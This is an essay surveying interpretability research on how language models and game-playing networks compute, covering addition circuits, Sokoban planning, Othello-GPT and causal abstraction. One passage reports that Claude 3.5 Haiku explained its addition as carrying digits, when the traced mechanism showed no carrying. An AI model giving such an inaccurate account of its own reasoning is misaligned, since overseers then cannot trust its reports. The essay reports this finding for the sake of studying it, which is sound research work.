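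The researchers located the relevant components by activation patching. They ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations, then ran it on "226 − 68 =" and swapped in the saved values for one component at a time. If a swap moved the output from 158 towards 38, that component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

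Within those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many neurons followed simple patterns. One neuron fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

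An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. The standard was fairly lenient, since the problems that activated a neuron most had to overlap only about 60% with the problems the heuristic covers. The interventions are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons matched to one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems where it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. In Pythia, the researchers also worked out which heuristics should apply to a given problem and switched off 25 of the matching neurons in each layer. Accuracy fell almost to zero, far lower than when they switched off the same number of neurons at random.

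In Llama 3 8B, the problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia from training step 23,000 to step 143,000 and saw the heuristics build up gradually rather than replace an earlier method, with no sign of a rival mechanism. They concluded that the models rely on these heuristics rather than on a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

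### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%) on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They started with how the models represent a number rather than with neurons.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 359 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base ten, and a straight-line component that grows with the number. A point that circles while it moves along a line traces a helix, so they call the whole pattern a generalised helix, although it has four circles:

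helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list has nine values, and C is a matrix that converts them into the model's activations.

To test whether GPT-J uses this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the helix's approximation of the activations for the right one. The helix recovered up to 86% as much of the right answer's score as the real activations did. The best nine directions found by a general-purpose compression method recovered 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order recovered almost nothing, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. The original helix did worse than the compression method on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that the models' representations of numbers have further structure.

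On their account, GPT-J then adds by the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the angle for 95 and every other number ending in 5.

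GPT-J needed only about 1% of its neurons to solve 80% of the sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a mixture of waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods, plus linear terms. Replacing the real inputs with values from these formulas preserved about 75% of performance. The equivalent replacement in the small modular network did not change accuracy, so the explanation of GPT-J is considerably less complete.

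Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect the layers use trigonometric identities, but other procedures, such as the Pizza algorithm, also start with two circles and end with the correct one. In Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for a + b explained less of the behaviour, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

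Circles have a practical advantage over a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line closely to GPT-J's representations of numbers (R² = 0.997) and tried adding positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On a long line, a small error is enough to confuse neighbouring numbers, but on the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart.

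### Mistakes of ten

GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They should have been if the model was failing to carry, because those are the sums that need a carry.

The circles explain this better. The table below scores some candidate answers to 36 + 59 as for the modular network, giving each circle equal weight and ignoring the straight line. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and 95 on that circle.

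| Period | 95 | 96 | 90 | 85 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total | 4.00 | 1.12 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 4.00 |

The nearest wrong number, 96, scores poorly, while 85 scores almost as high as the right answer. Numbers that are 10 apart fall at the same point on three of the four circles. 95 and 195 fall at the same point on all four, so the model needs the straight line or something else to tell them apart. The real scores are messier than these, but they also rise and fall with a period of 10. They also tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

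Marr suggested telling algorithms apart by how they fail, but this example shows how easily that can go wrong. A forgotten carry and a blurred circle both produce errors of exactly 10, so the researchers could distinguish them only by checking which sums had errors.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 together activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which promotes answers ending in 5. Combining the two paths gives 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

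Interventions on Claude mostly supported this account. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98, which keeps the right tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the features' labels don't fully predict their effect on the answer.

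The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text where no addition is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found it in academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 normally promote the answer 9, but the context also lets later features multiply the 9, and the model correctly outputs 27. The model reuses these features in different contexts, much as many parts of a program can use the same subroutine.

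After Claude answered that 36 + 59 is 95, the researchers asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method gives the right answer, but it isn't the algorithm Claude used. The features behind the answer in this conversation were the same ones as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

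Carrying that the researchers couldn't see would not account for the effects of suppressing features on the two paths. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so writing it out cannot have helped produce the 95. The researchers could still have missed some carrying, because their method provided satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of the mechanism. The example is good evidence that a model's description of its own method needs checking, though it doesn't show how often such descriptions are wrong.

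### Where the accounts of addition conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the scale of the description. Suppose a neuron's input rises and falls with a + b, with a period of 10, and the neuron fires only near the top of each wave. It will fire for sums ending in, for example, 4, 5 and 6. A researcher who looked only at that neuron would record a heuristic about last digits, while one who looked at all the neurons together might notice that many such rules come from one circle. Similarly, the rule "the first number is even" corresponds to the circle with period 2, and rules about ranges could come from the straight line or the circle with period 100. Since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, they may well have described the same neurons.

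Claude's two paths are also consistent with this account. The path for the last digit needs the information from a circle with period 10, and the path for approximate size needs the information from the straight line.

The accounts conflict over how the network gets from its representation of the inputs to its representation of the sum. The Clock combines two angles by a general formula, which works the same way for 6 + 9 as for 2 + 3, while a lookup table stores a separate entry for each combination. Both can start and end with the same representations, so we can't tell which one the network uses from those representations alone.

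Simple arithmetic shows why some intermediate step is necessary. Suppose a neuron adds up a contribution f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and fires if the total is positive. Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. This means the neuron will also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't fire only for sums equal to 5. The network needs other neurons before this one. They could be entries in a table, or they could compute the result jointly, as the neurons of the small modular network do.

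A sharper experiment would rotate the representation of 36 by one step on the circle with period 10 and leave everything else unchanged. If GPT-J uses the Clock, the last digit of the answer should go up by one whatever the second number is. If it uses separate rules that happen to be periodic, the last digit should go up by one for only some second numbers.

Work from 2026 has not resolved this question. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) divides earlier studies into those that found heuristics and those that found structured algorithms, and says that a unified understanding "remains open". It puts Lindsey and colleagues on the structured side, although they describe Claude as recombining heuristics, so the two labels evidently don't exclude each other.

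*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a related task. It defines the heuristics and the correct rule from the task itself, before looking inside any model, and then tests which best predicts the model's answers and its responses to interventions. This avoids one weakness of the neuron studies, in which researchers name the activation patterns they recognise. But the paper acknowledges that its methods can't rule out exact computation, and that a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

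All this evidence about addition also comes from fairly old models. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from October 2024. Later models may add differently, and so may models that split numbers into single digits, because they also need a way to combine the digits.

### A network that plans

A language model does addition in a single pass through the network. In puzzles, a network may be able to build up a solution gradually. The best-understood example is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and has to get each one onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

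In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, from rewards. Nobody gave it a planning procedure or a separate model of how moves change the board. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its earlier activations back into itself, and it runs through its three layers three times before each move.

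The researchers trained small linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and in which direction the network would later push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting.

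To check that the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route at its start. Depending on the layer, the network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with about 30% with random directions. They also got it to push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random directions.

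In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the procedure from the weights of another network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of these channels store the plan. For instance, a high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

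The planning procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. A small set of weights extends each path by a square at a time, preferably in a straight line.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights pass these back along the path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two paths compete for a box, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

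Erasing the stored values in the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which competing paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active. They also found the main parts of this procedure in four more networks they had trained separately. In another test, they used a board of 40 by 40 squares, although the original network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which kept long paths from fading, and the network solved the level.

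An engineer would probably write a different procedure. The network usually takes the shorter route, apparently because shorter routes tend to connect first, and it doesn't seem to store their lengths. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Their account is partial because they could not label 21 of the channels, and the real weights are less regular than one would expect from the four steps.

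### Local rules in Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of random legal moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Its predictions are legal more than 99% of the time.

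*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board, and infers that the network must have internalised regularities in the rules. Experiments support this inference, since linear probes can read the state of each square from the network's activations, and changing that state in the activations changes which moves the network predicts. But these results could hold whether the network has one general procedure or thousands of narrow ones.

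An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, favoured many partial rules over a single algorithm. For example, if someone has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This is often right but not always, because the rule doesn't check whose discs were on B4 and C4. Later layers usually correct the mistakes.

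The network has similar rules for legal moves. For 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, the report found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detects the pattern or a small group of patterns that includes it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested how much of the network such rules explain. They fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, using the board state and the last move. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Replacing those neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, but removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

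Finer interventions had weaker effects. The researchers switched off the neurons that detect one particular pattern that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, this almost eliminated the network's prediction of that square in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the network evidently has other ways of predicting the square. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits, found by another researcher, that carry colour changes from one turn to the next and don't follow local rules.

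### What separates the puzzles

The Sokoban network's algorithm uses a rule as local as any in Othello-GPT: "extend this path one square to the right." The network applies this rule on every square and then applies it again to the result, whereas Othello-GPT has a separate neuron, or several, for the same pattern in different places.

The networks' architectures explain part of this difference. The Sokoban network is convolutional, so it uses the same weights at every square, and a rule it learns in one corner works everywhere. Othello-GPT receives moves as a list of tokens and has no built-in way to reuse a rule across the board. Readers of the 2024 report also commented that replaying a game move by move can take 60 sequential steps, while Othello-GPT has eight layers. It can't compute the new board by updating the finished board from the previous turn, because both should be ready by the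 same layer. Approximate rules that run in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

Recurrence doesn't seem to be essential for planning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer, represents good future moves and depends on those representations in certain positions. Looking ahead helps in both Sokoban and chess, whereas Othello-GPT learned from random moves and so had nothing to gain by planning. The task probably determines whether a network looks ahead, and the architecture whether it can reuse one rule in different parts of the board. Nobody has properly separated these two effects, which would require training both architectures on both games.

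### Is a vote an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with algorithms, but the procedure they describe has definite representations and steps. If nᵢ(a, b) is the activation of neuron i for the numbers a and b, and vᵢ(c) is how much the neuron's output favours the answer c, then the network's score for c is roughly

score(c) = Σ nᵢ(a, b) vᵢ(c)

and it outputs the answer with the highest score. This is a weighted vote. Given the list of neurons, a programmer could write it in a few lines, so by Marr's definition it is an algorithm. By "algorithm" Nikankin and colleagues mean something stronger, a robust procedure that generalises, like the column addition that children learn.

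The small modular network also adds up contributions from hundreds of neurons, but people call its method an algorithm because a single short formula describes all their contributions. So the open question for GPT-J is whether such a formula accounts for most of the contributions. The helix is a good candidate, and the 75% that Kantamneni and Tegmark recovered roughly measures how well it accounts for them.

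A commenter on the Othello report made a similar point using the theory of circuits. A short program converted into a parallel circuit can look like a collection of unrelated checks. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the right circuit for every input size. The commenter suggested that a list of heuristics may count as an algorithm in the same sense.

Othello-GPT's rules for legal moves do well by this standard, since one sentence about trapped discs generates all 1,036 patterns. Many of these rules are hardly heuristics, because any one of the patterns is enough to make a move legal. The rules for tracking colours are closer to heuristics. GPT-J does less well because its representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a formula for two-digit sums may not cover longer ones, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length.

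A bag of heuristics also resembles what Marr called a Type 2 theory, in which the interaction between processes has no description simpler than itself. Addition has a Type 1 theory, but that doesn't guarantee that a network adds cleanly.

The resemblance is only partial. In Marr's example of protein folding, leaving out one force can send the whole process in the wrong direction. When the contributions of separate heuristics add up, leaving one out usually just narrows the winning answer's lead, which fits the fairly modest damage from removing one type of heuristic. Researchers can therefore study the heuristics separately to some extent, which they couldn't do if each one's effect depended on all the others. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons whose output only matters to later neurons, and these are harder to study separately.

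Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a language model can use several kinds of mechanism in parallel on the same task, so it is a mistake to ask whether such models as a class run on shallow rules or on something deeper. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model may form concepts, connect them into facts about the world, and sometimes find a compact circuit that captures the principle behind many facts. The higher tiers don't replace simpler methods. Beckmann and Queloz see this mix of mechanisms as an important difference from human thinking and a reason for caution about trusting the models.

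The evidence fits "several mechanisms at once" better than either a single algorithm or many partial rules, but that description covers arrangements that fail in different ways. In the Dallas example, the route through Texas and the shortcut to Austin can each supply the whole answer. A correct reply therefore doesn't show which one produced it, and the model might do worse on an obscure town for which it never learned a shortcut. For 36 + 59, Claude needs both of its paths, because one estimates the size of the sum and the other looks up the last digit. If the estimate is too rough, the answer should be off by a multiple of ten, and if the lookup goes wrong, the last digit should be wrong.

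## When does a network count as carrying out an algorithm?

The disagreement over GPT-J is partly about what it takes to carry out an algorithm. Without a blueprint, researchers have to propose which activations stand for which quantities in an algorithm, and they need a way to tell whether the proposal is right. Philosophers call this the problem of implementation. Here, implementing an algorithm means carrying it out, which is a broader sense of the word than in Marr's third level.

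In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a precise answer based on interventions. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values affects the algorithm's output in the same way that the matching change inside the network affects the network's output. This relation is called causal abstraction.

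### An example small enough to check by hand

The example comes from a psychological test of abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of squares is like a pair of circles, and a square with a circle is like a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, while pigeons and several other species have so far failed.

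The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. If A₁ to A₄ are the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1, then

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 ("alike") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

This is the simple, or high-level, model. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

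H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum H₁ + H₂, or d₁ for short, is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The sum H₃ + H₄, or d₂, does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output neuron gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. Altogether, the output is

Y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

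The network's answer is "alike" if Y is 0 and "not alike" if Y is positive.

To test whether the network follows the algorithm, we can use activation patching, called an interchange intervention in this context. We run the network on one input, the base, and replace some of its activations with their values from another input, the source. The table shows the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) first on its own and then with H₁ and H₂ taken from the source input (0, 1, 0, 0).

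| | Base input alone | With H₁ and H₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|
| H₁, H₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| H₃, H₄ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | Not alike | Alike |
| B₁, B₂ in the simple model | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simple model's answer | Not alike | Alike |

The swap in effect made the network's first pair mismatched, giving it two mismatched pairs. The network then gave the same answer that the simple model gives when B₁ changes from 1 to 0. The minus signs in the output weights are essential. With +0.99, the altered run would give 1.98, or "not alike", and so would any ordinary input with two mismatched pairs.

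The comparison depends on a map from the network's states to the model's variables. H₁ and H₂ together stand for B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. H₃ and H₄ stand for B₂ in the same way, Y stands for C, and the map ignores the second hidden layer. A source that began with (1, 0) would have given H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 0 instead of 0 and 1. The map assigns B₁ = 0 in both cases, and the rest of the network also handles them identically, because only the sum affects the output. For the same reason, the network and the model agree for all 256 combinations of base and source.

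The general condition is an equation. Let N be the network, M the simple model, and i an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states of N into values of M's variables, and ω translates interventions on N into interventions on M. Then M is a causal abstraction of N if

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(M_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the simple model. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone doesn't say where in the network each variable is. In a constructive abstraction, the stricter kind in the example, each variable also has its own separate set of neurons.

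If the network and the model give the same outputs only on ordinary inputs, they compute the same function, which is a fact about Marr's computational level. Agreement under interventions is evidence about the steps between input and output.

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this score interchange intervention accuracy and treats it as a measure of how faithful the simple model is. But a score of 80% might mean that the simple model is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by swapping values between every pair of inputs in a sample and grouping the inputs for which the swap works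 in both directions.

### Looking along the right axes

In the example, each variable has neurons of its own. Training doesn't usually arrange things so neatly, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network with two hidden neurons to show what can go wrong. It computes "and", so its answer should be true only if both inputs are 1. The hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20°:

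h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°, h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The answer is true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for every other input it is below 1.8, so the network is always right.

Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for the first input. We run (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1), so the network should respond as if both inputs were true. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers false. If we instead rotate the two hidden values back by 20°, swap the first coordinate, and then undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers true. The network keeps the two inputs separate, but neither has its own neuron.

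The researchers' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the swaps match the simple model as often as possible. They applied it to a small network that had learned the same-or-different task from examples. Matching variables to separate groups of neurons did not give an exact fit, but after a rotation the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

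DAS also gave a perfect score for a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The simple model had one variable, for whether the first word implies the second. But the part of the network that matched this variable stored the two words side by side and had not yet computed the relation between them. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has computed the variable at the point where researchers find it. In the same-or-different network, however, the researchers could not break the variable down into the separate objects.

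Nobody assigns an algorithm's variables to neurons in a learned network, so a failed match between the two may only mean that researchers looked along the wrong axes of the network's activation space. They therefore need some freedom in how they map the network's states to the algorithm's variables, but more freedom also makes it easier to find a match that reflects the mapping instead of the network.

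### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
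2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values some input could produce, which are the ones researchers normally use. The proof relies on each layer's activations uniquely identifying the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input, compute the values of the algorithm's variables and output them as coordinates. When someone changes a coordinate, the reverse map can return a state that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map has to encode everything about the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and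 colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

The conditions are mild, but the hand-built network above fails the second one, because its first hidden layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). No map can recover the first object from that layer, so the network can't implement an algorithm that needs to keep that object there. Transformers seem to lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations.

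The theorem doesn't affect claims at Marr's computational level, since the network still has to compute the right function. But it would make claims at the algorithmic level worthless. A network that adds with waves would also count as adding column by column and carrying. If Claude meets the theorem's conditions and the maps are unrestricted, even its mistaken report that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 would count as true.

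Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. They trained a small network on the same-or-different task and used rotations and more complicated maps to look for the two comparisons. With rotations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the comparisons were. With the more complicated maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Those maps also reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

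They then tested the sentences about John and Mary on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them, and the match was perfect for untrained models of every size. The maps evidently supplied the ability that these models lacked. The theorem didn't guarantee these results, because the fifth condition doesn't hold in these cases.

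One algorithm never scored much above 50% with any map. It copies the first object into an intermediate variable and works out the answer from there in one step. The complicated maps matched most of the other algorithms well, though Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this difficulty as if it applied to the experiments in general. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm, because the first object does seem to be recoverable from the network's activations.

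### Walls that run word processors

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational states, then every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves through a series of states. A rock, for example, is in a slightly different physical state each minute. Someone can label the first "state 1", the second "state 4" and so on, following the automaton's sequence, and the rock's history will match it. In 1992, John Searle suggested that the movements of molecules in a wall contain some pattern with the same structure as the WordStar word processor.

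In a standard reply, David Chalmers argued that an object implements a computation only if it would also have matched the computation in other circumstances. The labels on the rock describe only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the automaton had been in state 2. Chalmers also required the computation's separate parts to correspond to separate parts of the object, with the same causal relations between them.

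Causal abstraction already includes these requirements, since an interchange intervention tests what would have happened if one part had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore treat the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. However, its conclusion is narrower than the earlier claim that a rock implements every algorithm, because the theorem only lets a network implement the algorithms for a task it can already do.

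In both arguments, the mapping does the computing. Someone has to work out what the automaton does before they can label the rock's states, and the maps in the theorem must already contain the algorithm's results. This suggests that the mapping should be simple compared with the algorithm it is supposed to reveal. It is harder to judge how simple, which raises the problem of how long a faithful description has to be.

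### Many explanations of one small network

Even simple maps can allow more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either.

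The network was small enough to search exhaustively in two ways. The first search found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical operations that fit their activations. The second search started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 groupings of neurons that matched an algorithm's variables under every interchange intervention, with some for each algorithm. Together, the searches produced 45,702 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible.

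Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

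Méloux and colleagues' count overstates the problem for algorithmic explanation, because they treat the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations. In Marr's terms, these differ only in implementation. But the second search tested only two algorithms and both matched perfectly, so even the strict version of the test can fail to identify a single algorithm. The first search has a different weakness, because a part of the network that can compute XOR on its own may not be what produces the answer in the full network.

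Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have several good explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points, without insisting on one. If the aim is only to predict and control a network, several good explanations may be as useful as one. But for someone who wants to know whether the network carries digits when it adds, yes and no are incompatible answers.

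In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest making progress by testing narrower claims. They examined ten copies of a language model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One copy needed only one attention head to carry the answer to a task and another needed five, though their accuracies were similar (99% and 97%). Each copy has a definite minimum number of heads that is enough to carry the answer, even if several sets of that size would work.

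They proved that the cost of establishing such a claim depends on how easily an experiment can distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If each intervention provides D units of information about the difference on average, and the acceptable risk of error is α, then establishing the claim takes at least

ln(1/α) / D

interventions on average. With a 5% risk and D = 0.01, that is about 300. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough. This happens, for example, when two networks have identical outputs and the experimenter can see only outputs. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and about nine in ten cost roughly what they had predicted.

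These tests swap the outputs of whole attention heads, so the result cannot come from a cleverly chosen map. However, they establish only where the information is.

### Should the maps be linear?

The simplest reply to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. These can turn and stretch the space of activations but can't bend it, so they can't hide a lookup table. They are also likely to suit neural networks, because each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore easily use information that lies along a direction.

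Experiments on Pythia offer some evidence that linear maps come closer than complicated ones to measuring something about the model. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complicated map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, but the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

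One problem with this reply is that some networks store information non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called onion representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same line at different scales.

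The number 3.7 can similarly store a 3 and a 7. We can read the 7 by first removing the 3, but no rotation will separate the digits, because they are on a single line. A researcher who used only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the second symbol separately.

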